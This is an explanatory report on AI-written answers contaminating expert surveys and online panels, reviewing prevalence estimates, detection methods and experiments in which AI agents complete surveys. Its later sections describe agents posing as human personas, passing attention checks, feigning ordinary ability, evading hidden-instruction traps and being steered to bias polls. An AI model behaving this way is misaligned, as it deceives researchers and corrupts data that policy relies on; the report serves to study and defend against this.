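# AI-generated answers in expert surveys and expert elicitation

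## What is expert elicitation, and how can AI-written answers get into it?

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting judgements, often as probabilities, from people chosen for their knowledge. It is used when a decision must be made before there is conclusive evidence. Climate scientists have estimated the probability that the Atlantic's overturning circulation will collapse, other specialists have estimated what small nuclear reactors will cost, and AI researchers have guessed the year by which machines will outperform people at every task. Procedures range from in-person interviews to 15-minute web forms.

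A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer any of these questions in fluent prose and give a plausible number. Contamination means that data meant to record people's own judgements include answers whose content came from an LLM. The contamination share, written *c*, is the fraction of such answers in a dataset.

### What the answers stand for

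In his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, an engineer who ran many such studies on climate and energy, treats an elicited probability as a statement of what one person believes, given all the formal and informal evidence that person has. He aims to show the range of responsible opinion in a field, and generally advises against combining the experts' judgments into one distribution. Surveys of AI researchers are closer to opinion polls. They put short questions to thousands of people and publish a median or a mean. This report covers both methods because both publish what informed people believe about something that nobody can yet measure.

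AI Impacts, the research group that runs the largest recurring survey of AI researchers, argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that asking experts is useful because policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future. It says the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The group calls the results rough estimates, but William Sutherland and Mark Burgman, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, complain that policy makers use expert evidence "as though it were data".

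All of this assumes that the person named or sampled exists, belongs to the group in question, and gives their own judgement. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked respondents for "your current best guesses". It went out some months before the release of ChatGPT, when there was no need to explain that "your" excluded answers written by AI.

The assumption matters because different groups can give very different answers to similar questions. One example is the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for a nearly identical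 question put to the audience of a Harvard event. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 in a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarise. The wordings and dates differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from who was answering. Nobody can check any of these figures against the outcome, so their value depends on knowing whose beliefs they represent.

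### Who answers, and who checks

Most direct measurements of contamination come from crowdsourcing platforms, services such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk that pay people to complete online tasks and surveys. Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked", a promise that Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, consider under growing threat. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, give the platforms more credit: Prolific and its competitor CloudResearch keep persistent identities, track behaviour over time, verify devices and look for anomalies across surveys. (One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

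Grace and colleagues, by contrast, invited specific experts to their 2023 survey. They collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues, found email addresses for 92% of them, and sent each of those people a private link. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. Respondents could claim $50 or an equivalent reward for a survey with an estimated median length of 16 minutes, or nearly $190 an hour.

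Forecasting panels require more work from experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited scientists, economists and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. They also wrote explanations of their forecasts, called rationales, which averaged 92 words.

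Peer review and press enquiries are less obvious forms of elicitation, but they rest on the same assumption. An editor wants a particular researcher's assessment of a manuscript, and a reporter wants a comment from someone who knows the subject.

| Setting | Who answers | What ties the answer to a person | What the respondent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing platform | Anyone who registers and passes the checks | ID check, account history, device data | A fee for each completed task |
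| Invited expert survey | Researchers whom the organisers pick, for example from conference papers | A private link to a known email address | Often a flat reward |
| Forecasting panel | Experts and proven forecasters whom the organisers select | The selection itself and repeated contact | Interest, influence, sometimes money for accuracy |
| Peer review | Researchers whom an editor or conference invites | An account, usually with a publication record behind it | Rarely money; standing, or the right to submit papers |
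| Service that finds experts for journalists | Anyone who replies to a reporter's request | Often little beyond the credentials the source supplies | Publicity, links to a website |

The checks in the third column mostly establish who holds an account or a mailbox. They are a good defence against invented respondents but do little to stop a real professor from letting a chatbot answer, which is the more plausible problem with invited experts.

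The incentives do not line up neatly either. A flat fee pays the same for two minutes of effort as for twenty, on a platform or in an expert survey, though a well-paid researcher is likelier to be saving time than chasing $50. Paying for accuracy changes the temptation. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI sycophancy and decision-making*, ran a prediction survey in which a lottery selected 2% of respondents for a payment if their forecast fell within set bounds. A respondent who thinks a model forecasts better than they do has a reason to copy it under such a scheme. (No organiser can pay out on a correct forecast of human extinction.)

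*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence from online studies, rates the risk of AI contamination as highest for text-rich tasks and lower for supervised or identity-vetted settings. An expert panel that requires written rationales is both text-rich and vetted, so the ranking does not show how exposed it is. Not every bad answer on a paid platform comes from an AI model. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* attributes most data-quality problems there to poor methodology and fraudulent human users.

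### Five routes, one question

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the extinction question in its 2023 wording. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of human researchers answered between 0% and 70%. A hypothetical researcher would answer 1% without using a model.

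An AI-written answer may not need a real expert at all. It can come from an invented expert, a named source with claimed credentials who does not exist, and it then adds to the dataset without replacing anyone's answer. Whoever operates the false identity can choose the number or leave it to the model, in which case the answer will be near 10%. Surveys that use published papers to decide whom to invite are hard to enter this way, while open calls for experts are much easier.

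If she does exist, she can give the link to an AI agent, a model that operates a web browser or other software and can complete a survey by itself. The dataset then shows about 10% under a real person's name instead of her own 1%. She can also open the survey herself, paste the question into a chatbot and type in the reply, which leads to the same recorded number. Both are delegated answers, meaning that a model made the judgement and not only the wording. An analyst who sees only the final dataset cannot tell the two apart.

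Milder help produces an "AI-assisted" answer, and its effect on the estimate depends on when the expert asks for it. If she settles on 1% and then asks a model to tidy her rationale, her estimate stays the same. If she asks for considerations first and the reply contains a figure, her estimate may drift towards it, perhaps to 3% or 4%. Morgan describes this mechanism, called anchoring, in which people who start from a given value adjust away from it too little. He asks for the best estimate last in his own interviews for this reason, and a chatbot that opens with "around 10%" defeats that precaution. Brooksby and Morozova (2025), in *The What, When and Why of AI Use in Online Preference Elicitation*, found a noticeable effect of AI use on tasks where the advice could anchor people to a particular number. Their participants were reporting their own preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Experts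 with settled views may move less, though perhaps not on questions they have hardly considered.

The last route can't be observed on the day of the survey, because the AI's influence comes earlier. Suppose the expert has spent a year discussing AI risk with models, now sincerely believes the answer is 8%, and gives that answer without help. This isn't contamination as defined above, since the belief is hers, and Morgan's definition allows for evidence of every kind. But if several hundred researchers took their view from the same few models, their answers would be less independent, and the survey would contain fewer separate judgements than respondents.

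When experts delegate their answers to an AI model, both low and high estimates move towards the middle. Our researcher's 1% becomes 10%, and so does a colleague's 60%. The models' typical answer is above the human median and below the human mean, so delegated answers scattered evenly through the 2023 sample would raise the median, lower the mean and narrow the spread.

The 10% figure varies by model. Kauk estimated that a typical model's answer rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, so the recorded figure would depend partly on which product a respondent uses. The models also had no web access and answered a single English prompt, which also asked for an interval, a cause and an explanation. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published expert polls.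 A researcher who has a model answer the question may therefore be submitting an inexact version of earlier survey results to the next survey.

### How the routes fit the published classifications

Rilla and colleagues describe three variants of the problem. In full delegation, an agent completes the whole study with little or no human oversight. In partial mediation, a participant uses a model for part of the task, such as translation, ideas or strategy. Spillover occurs when people change their behaviour because of earlier contact with models, or because they expect models to be present, even if no model is used for the answer. They stress that there is no clear cutoff between mediation and delegation.

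Rothschild and colleagues, in a reply criticising research on survey-taking agents, distinguish three cases by what an attacker must build: people who use a model to help with answers, agents that complete a survey after a human supplies the link, and agents that operate inside a managed panel without human involvement.

| Route | Whose judgement goes on record | Rilla and colleagues | Rothschild and colleagues |
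|---|---|---|---|
| Invented expert | A model's or the operator's | Full delegation, if an agent answers | Agent inside a panel, if no human is involved |
| Agent answers for a real invitee | A model's | Full delegation | Agent with a supplied link |
| Respondent pastes a model's judgement | A model's | Partial mediation | Assisted responding |
| Respondent uses a model for ideas or wording | Mixed, or the respondent's | Partial mediation | Assisted responding |
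| Opinion formed by talking to models | The respondent's | Closest to spillover | No category |

Both schemes were built for online survey research and are awkward to apply to expert surveys. They put a researcher who copies a model's probability in the same class as one who uses a model to correct her grammar, because in both cases a human fills in the form. But an expert survey is meant to collect the expert's own probability, so a pasted answer belongs in the same class as one submitted by an AI agent, even if the mouse movements look human.

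It is less clear where legitimate help ends. Experts have always consulted papers, colleagues and software before giving an estimate. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* asks when AI use should count as part of the normal background of human responding, and argues that a study must specify which "target cognitive system" it means to measure. Survey organisers could reasonably want the judgement of researchers working with their usual tools, including AI, but they would have to say so, and readers could no longer treat each answer as a separate opinion.

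### Openly simulated samples

Some researchers openly use models to stand in for survey respondents. These "silicon samples" are not contamination, because the researchers disclose them. Kauk's 241 answers were likewise published as data about models, but they would be contamination if someone submitted them under the names of 241 researchers.

Open simulations are still useful here because they show what large sets of model answers look like. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT the age, sex, politics and other traits of 7,530 real participants in an American election study, then asked it how warmly each would feel towards various social groups. The averages were close to the human ones, but the answers varied less than people's do. When the team related the scores to participants' traits, 48% of the coefficients differed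 significantly from those in the human data. The main tests used GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, and the subject was public opinion, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would imitate an AI researcher. Newer models' answers have also varied less than people's, at least on the extinction question, where the standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points across Kauk's models and 23.0 across the human researchers.

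## How often do paid survey takers use AI to answer?

Published estimates range from 0% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers have counted different behaviours, on different tasks, on platforms of very unequal quality. On Prolific, a model contributes to the answers in roughly 1% of all submissions, and probably in 4% to 10% of submissions to surveys with open-ended questions. AI agents that complete a survey on their own seem to be rare on the better platforms. The people in these studies answer surveys for money, many of them several hundred a year, so no figure applies directly to experts who answer one or two by invitation.

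### Summarising medical abstracts in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They collected 46 distinct summaries around 1 June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. To estimate which summaries came from AI, they trained a detector on human summaries from an older run of the same task and on summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. The detector marked 21 of the 46 as AI-made at a 50% threshold and 15 at a 98% threshold.

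Later papers quote this result as "33–46%", a range that reflects only the choice of threshold. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals around the two figures together span 20% to 61%. Keystroke logs provide some evidence that the detector works, since it marked as human all five summaries that involved no pasting.

A month later the group moved the task to Prolific, with co-authors from Prolific and Microsoft. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023; journal version 2025), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first gave 168 workers no instructions about AI. Using a new detector, they estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries were AI-made, depending on how they turned its scores into a total. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave 28.5%. Their own detector did not use keystroke data, yet it flagged 55% of the summaries whose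 writers had copied text and only 9% of the others. Some of that 9% may be from people who retyped a chatbot's output. If all of it were false alarms, and the same false-alarm rate applied to every worker, the true share would be nearer 28%.

On 23 July 2023 the team assigned 720 further workers at random to nine versions of the task. Some workers saw no request about AI, some saw an indirect one to summarise "in your own words", and some saw a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. The team crossed these with two obstacles: showing the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy its text, or disabling copy and paste. The detector gave these estimates of AI use:

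| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking people directly not to use AI lowered the estimated share of summaries written with AI from 27.6% to 24.0%, and disabling copy and paste instead lowered it to 24.1%. Doing both lowered it to 15.8%, or about one summary in six. The "about half" in the paper's abstract refers to this combined effect. Each group had about 80 people, so every figure is uncertain by roughly four to seven percentage points.

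Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they had used AI, promising no penalty for saying yes. Of the workers who had faced no request or obstacle, 15.8% said yes, compared with 3.0% of those who had received only the direct request not to use AI. The detector's estimate of AI use in the latter group was still 24.0%, so the request seems to have reduced admissions much more than it reduced AI use. The researchers also found 31 workers with near-certain signs of AI use, who had either finished faster than anyone could read and type or pasted text with line breaks typical of ChatGPT's website. Of these, 11 admitted using AI. An expert survey that forbids AI and then asks respondents whether they complied could also undercount AI use.

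The direct request also had a drawback. Among summaries that the detector classified as human-written, those written under that request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

This task is a poor model of how invited experts answer a questionnaire, and a somewhat better model of how they write a rationale. The work is tedious, a chatbot can do it very easily, and it doesn't involve the worker's own opinion. The data are also more than three years old, and the team expected its estimates to become outdated quickly.

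### What survey takers admit to

Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked about 800 Prolific users how they answer open-ended survey questions, and promised that admitting to AI use would not affect their eligibility for later studies. Zulkey reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024) that about two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer such questions, about a quarter sometimes used one, and fewer than 10% used one very frequently. The "third of respondents" in later articles is therefore the share of people who have ever used AI this way, and the share of answers written with AI must be a good deal smaller. The most common reason for using it was needing help to express their thoughts, so the judgements may still be the respondents' own.

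Two surveys from the summer of 2026 found less AI use. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,201 German residents about their work on Prolific. Six percent reported using AI to generate responses or pick multiple-choice options, about a fifth reported using it only for minor language revisions, and 73% reported not using it.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The others took part in a list experiment, a method for sensitive questions in which each person reports only how many statements on a list are true for them. Only some of the lists included the statement about AI use, so the difference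 in average counts between the two kinds of list estimates the share of people who had used it. This estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct figure, which suggests that shame in front of the researchers did not lower the direct figure much.

Question wording may explain some of the gap between 11% and a third. Romberg and colleagues offered language revision as a separate answer, and about a fifth of their respondents chose it. Some of those people might well have said no if asked only whether AI had "helped". A more serious weakness of self-reports shows up when researchers can compare them with records.

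### What donated chat histories show

Sehgal and colleagues matched Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories to their survey submission records by time. The workers, who used ChatGPT at least weekly, had donated their chat histories for an earlier study, and the team then asked them for their Prolific records. The matched data cover 408 people and 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

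In 12,564 of these submissions (1.76%), the worker sent ChatGPT at least one message while the task was open. A newer model then classified each exchange by whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to something the study required. Proofreading an answer the worker had already given did not count, so the measure is close to this report's definition of contamination. The model flagged 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). Its classification matched a human coder's on 88 of 100 submissions.

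Yet 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once. The share of workers is much higher than the share of submissions because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, and a single assisted one was enough for a worker to be counted. Just 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, more than 200 each. Without them, the share of submissions that were assisted falls to 0.40%.

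The histories also suggest that workers underreport their AI use. In a follow-up to the survey, 63% of respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly. If the 408 donors are typical of these weekly users, and no other workers have used AI on a study, then about 43% of all workers have used it on one, three times the share the surveys found. That may be too high for the whole pool, because the donors were experienced workers with many opportunities to use AI. Some people may also have forgotten a single exchange from two years earlier.

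The 1% estimate could be too low or too high. Three-quarters of the donors also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the team did not see those conversations. People who habitually cheat may also have been less willing to share their chat histories, although the workers who declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. But the sample consisted of weekly ChatGPT users, so it probably overstates the rate for all survey takers. Use of other chatbots might double the figure, but it is hard to see how it could multiply it by ten.

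About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so a questionnaire that asks only for numbers can also be affected. AI use was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and among people who used ChatGPT more each day. These conditions seem likely to apply to AI researchers taking a well-paid survey, though a longer task also gives people more time to open a chatbot. The rate of AI use did not rise detectably over the three years.

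Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. They paid all 60 workers whose chats included the study's ban on AI and whose payment decisions were on record.

### Pasting, typing and traps

Higher figures come from studies that look for signs of AI in open-ended answers. The highest widely circulated figure for Prolific is 45%, from Rilla and colleagues. They report "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but their account of the pilot study shows that 45% is the share of participants who copied or pasted anything on one page with an open-ended question. Some of those answers were obviously AI-made, such as abstract summaries of the study's instructions. Others may have come from people who copied a phrase from the question or drafted their answer elsewhere, so 45% is an upper limit on AI use for that page.

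For the main study, the team disabled pasting and set several traps, which caught far fewer people:

- 0.2% failed a visible CAPTCHA test.
- 2.7% received a low score from an invisible test that rates how human a visitor's behaviour looks.
- 1.6% used the word "hazelnut", which appeared only in a hidden instruction, white text that a person does not see but a model reads.
- 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

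Together, the traps caught at most about 9% of participants, which would be the total if no two traps had caught the same person. The reported overlap was small, with only two of the 16 people who wrote "hazelnut" scoring low on the invisible test. Several participants passed every test and still submitted identical nonsense answers.

Keystroke records give a firmer estimate. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined three Prolific studies from May to July 2025, with 928 participants. A tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then checked by hand whether that person could have typed it. About 9% of participants could not have typed their answers, despite measures to deter outsourcing. That figure covers all outsourcing, not only AI use. The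 flagged participants were more than twice as likely to share a location with someone else in the study, so another person may have answered for some of them.

Westwood and Frederick audited one platform in early 2026, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI use. Sehgal and colleagues give the resulting rate as 4.4%. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis, and think the rate is probably higher than a researcher would find after routine quality controls. The objection about disclosure is fair, but the rate does not look inflated, since it is half of what Asher and colleagues found with deterrents in place. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) also reports a rate under 10% on Prolific, but over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

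These rates are compatible with AI use in 1% of all submissions. The higher ones come from studies with open-ended questions, while the chat histories cover everything workers did on the platform, including short tasks that required no writing. About 57% of the AI-assisted submissions in the chat histories involved free-form answers. Nobody has published the share of studies that ask for such answers, but if it were one in ten, the rate of AI use within those studies would be nearly 6%.

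An expert survey with several text boxes is more like the open-ended studies than like the average Prolific task, so 4% to 10% is a better starting guess for its rate of AI use than 1%. This guess doesn't account for differences between experts and paid workers.

### How common are AI agents?

So far the evidence is mostly about people who consult a chatbot. The public alarm is about AI agents, and it grew after Westwood showed in 2025 that an agent could pass the usual checks in a survey. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, writes that people using AI for help are "relatively common", while autonomous agents in real surveys are "largely imagined".

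In April 2026 he and his colleagues published a test of that view. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups of about 400. An automated check of each respondent's browser environment looked for agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. (The study's abstract counts ten platforms, some of which evidently supplied more than one group, and gives a range of 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk.)

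Even the 16% may include few language models. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When his team ran three chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The flagged respondents were probably scripted bots, which have been a problem in online surveys for years.

**How much the validation proves.** Before the study, the team tested the tool on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. It flagged all of the agent surveys and none of the human ones. But even if its true false positive rate (the share of human surveys it wrongly flags) were 2.4%, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 124 human surveys, since 0.976^124 ≈ 0.05. The test therefore does not rule out a false positive rate of up to about 2.4%, which is more than the share of responses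 that the tool flagged outside Mechanical Turk.

The tool's false-alarm rate must have been below 2.4% in practice, because at that rate it would have flagged about 115 of 4,800 real people, and it flagged fewer than 48 respondents in total. All of those flags could be false alarms, so the result is consistent with no AI agents on those platforms. False alarms cannot explain the Mechanical Turk result, because a 2.4% rate would produce only about ten among 400 respondents, and the tool flagged about 64.

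Missed agents are a bigger worry. The 125 agent surveys came from only five agents (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and one that Prolific built), each running the survey 25 times. Catching these five repeatedly is little evidence that the tool would catch an agent designed to avoid detection. If the tool missed half of the agents in the real samples, the true share could be near 2%.

Prolific built the tool and funded the study. Two of the authors work there, and a third used to advise the company. The result is good for Prolific's business, and its chief executive cited the study in an open letter that questioned how widespread AI agents are (Bradley, 2026). Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the project, told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify its claims because Prolific has not made the tool available to outside researchers. Gordon has invited Westwood to run his own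 agent against the company's checks. That would be informative, but it would add only one agent to the five in the study, and Prolific would still control the tool.

An independent study partly fills the gap. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people almost never did. One looks for typing that is too fast, too even or too sparse. Others use hidden instructions, or questions that a model can answer and hardly any person can. Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five. The team then surveyed people on seven platforms:

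| Sample | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

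The 6.0% failure rate on Prolific is not significantly different from the 2.4% among people tested in person. Taken at face value and corrected for that 2.4%, it would mean that about 4% of Prolific respondents were agents, but this is probably too high, because a person who pastes text or looks up an answer can also fail. This may also explain why the rates here are so much higher than those Gordon and colleagues report. Their tool checks the browser, which looks normal when a person copies an answer from ChatGPT, whereas the typing test can give the same result whether a person or an agent pastes the text. Another possible reason is that they recruited people with high approval ratings.

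The studies consistently found Mechanical Turk far worse than Prolific. The difference matters less now because Mechanical Turk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. None of the seven samples resembles a list of invited researchers, who get private links that already keep out most false accounts.

### What range to believe

The ranges below are judgements from the evidence, not formal confidence intervals.

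| What is counted | Plausible range | Main evidence | Use for invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced Prolific workers who have ever used AI on a study | 40–70% | Chat histories from Sehgal and colleagues | Very little: experts have far fewer occasions |
| All Prolific submissions in which a model contributed to an answer | 1–2% | The same histories, with an allowance for other chatbots | A low starting guess for a short survey |
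| Prolific submissions to surveys with open-ended questions | 4–10% | Asher and colleagues; Westwood and Frederick; Xu and Malkin | The nearest match for a survey with written answers |
| Long summarising tasks on Prolific | 15–35% | Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | A warning about long rationales, from old data |
| AI agents on Prolific | Under 1%, at most about 4% | Gordon and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Probably an overestimate of false accounts; no guide to delegation by real experts |
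| Bots and agents of any kind on Mechanical Turk | 10–40% | The same two studies | None |

The rate among experts could be above or below these ranges. An invited researcher usually needs the fee less, is more interested in the subject and has a reputation to protect. But many AI researchers use models all day, and among Prolific workers the odds of AI help roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. Asking about a specialist topic doesn't clearly prevent the problem. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes two surveys on Prolific from which the researchers had to remove falsified submissions. In a survey with 2,778 responses, like the one Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, 1% contamination would mean about 28 contaminated responses, and 10% would mean about 278.

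## Can an AI agent pass attention checks and complete a survey alone?

Yes, an AI agent can complete a single ordinary web survey without help and pass almost every attention check. Attention checks are survey items with a known correct response that researchers use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. Most off-the-shelf agents still leave traces in the way they type, paste or react to hidden text. Demonstrations so far have not shown an agent keeping an account on a well-run panel for months. This is reassuring for paid platforms, but much less so for expert surveys, which rarely require respondents to keep an account.

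### What attention checks catch

Researchers introduced attention checks to catch people who click without reading. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* describes such safeguards as a response to inattention and misunderstanding, not to an adversary that adapts. Newer items test whether a respondent makes claims that no honest person would make or shows abilities that hardly anyone has.

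| Type | Example | Who fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | A line that tells the reader to select "disagree" for the third option | People who skim, scripts that click at random |
| Reading comprehension | Program A lets exactly 400 people die; program B is a gamble between no deaths and 600. Which has the more certain effect? | People who skipped the passage |
| Impossible claim | Have you visited the moon? Do you live in Roscoville, Alabama (a town that doesn't exist)? | People who tick everything, pranksters, random scripts |
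| Task easy for a model, hard for a person (a "reverse shibboleth") | Write a program in Fortran, or quote the US Constitution exactly | A model that does what the item asks |

A language model reads every word, so an instruction or a comprehension question does not stop it. Passing one is even weak evidence that a respondent is not human. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, 90.9% of the respondents whom they did not suspect of using AI answered a comprehension question correctly. If humans pass at that rate, agents pass 99.8% of the time, and agents make up 1% of a sample, then removing everyone who fails raises the agents' share to 1.1%.

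The checks still work against careless people, including some who use chatbots. Only 67.4% of the respondents whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI passed the same question. They may have pasted in the written answers and clicked through the rest. (About 41 of these 46 people came from Mechanical Turk, so the platform could explain much of the difference.)

Reverse shibboleths test for too much ability instead of too little attention. Most people would decline to write a Fortran program in the middle of a survey, so a model can avoid detection by declining too.

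### Westwood's experiment

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini. In each run, the agent had a memory of its earlier answers and a randomly drawn persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party. One general prompt covered all the questions. Westwood repeated each main experiment 300 times with new personas.

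The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of 20 attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made no errors on 18 of the checks. It never claimed to have visited the moon or to live in Roscoville. One item asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks too hard for ordinary people. The task it tried most often was a calculus problem, which it still declined 88.3% of the time.

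The answers were also consistent with one another. Reported rent rose with income, and personas over 65 had children but spent no time at children's sports events. Personas without a high-school education named 30.0% of state capitals correctly, compared with 95.5% for those with a postgraduate degree.

404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time". That figure comes from 6,000 trials in which Westwood, to save time, had the model generate its answers directly instead of working through the survey page in a browser. The trials tested only the model's answers, not whether its typing or mouse movements would look human to a website. He also documented a complete run on Qualtrics, a widely used survey service, but that run doesn't show how often the agent would be detected.

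Westwood refined the prompt on questions about superhuman ability and on open-ended questions, then froze it for everything else. He had not tuned it on the attention checks, so the 99.8% pass rate is a fair test of how well it generalises. The 97.7% refusal rate is weaker evidence of that, because he had already tuned the prompt for the kind of task it refused.

He also showed that an operator can steer the answers. Adding one instruction to favour a party changed the Republican share on a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38.3% to either 97.3% or 1%, depending on the instruction. The agent still reported its persona's own party.

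The paper's best-known numbers come from seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased responses would have reversed which candidate was leading, and that 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. These numbers depend on how close the polls were, and hardly at all on AI. A two-point lead among 1,600 people is 32 people, so 33 extra responses for the other candidate reverse the order. AI changes the price of those responses, which Westwood puts at about $0.05 per survey, when a typical survey pays $1.50. He acknowledges that an attacker would still need accounts on the panel, and that the panel would have to select them for the poll.

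The agent often guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and its answers leaned that way. In a well-known experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a democracy, the agent's support for a strike was about 34 percentage points lower when the target was a democracy, compared with roughly 10 points lower among people in an earlier replication. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent's difference exceeded the human one by only 3 points. A survey whose organisers are visibly worried about AI risk might give a model similar cues.

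### Which checks still separate people from agents?

An AI agent can get through a survey using a small model. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three open models (versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on one machine with 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. Their test survey had a page of ordinary questions and a page of image questions, each with an attention check. Across 600 runs, the models usually reached the end, and they passed both checks every time.

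Those models could not process images. They relied on the descriptions and file names in the page's code, which often gave away the answer. When Panda and colleagues replaced these labels with meaningless ones, the models still finished the survey, but their accuracy on the image check fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. The team then tested three small models that can process images. Two never finished the survey, but the third, a version of Qwen, finished some runs and still did well on the image check without the labels. Hiding labels therefore helps against models that can't process images, but larger models have long been able to do so. It also removes the descriptions that blind respondents rely on.

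Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of agent in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. Between January and February 2026, they ran nine configurations 40 times each on a survey about AI that 3,242 people had already taken on Prolific. They told every agent to pass as a person and ignore planted instructions. Every configuration failed at least one check, but they did not all fail the same one. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed each of four checks.

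| Agent | Hidden instruction (most effective version) | reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visit looks | Attempt to paste | Invisible tick box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2, Ministral 3 and Qwen 3 Coder, run locally | 100% | 8–30% | 0% | 50–70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, with open browser software | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80–95% |
| Browser Use | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | 0% | 100% | 0% | 58% |
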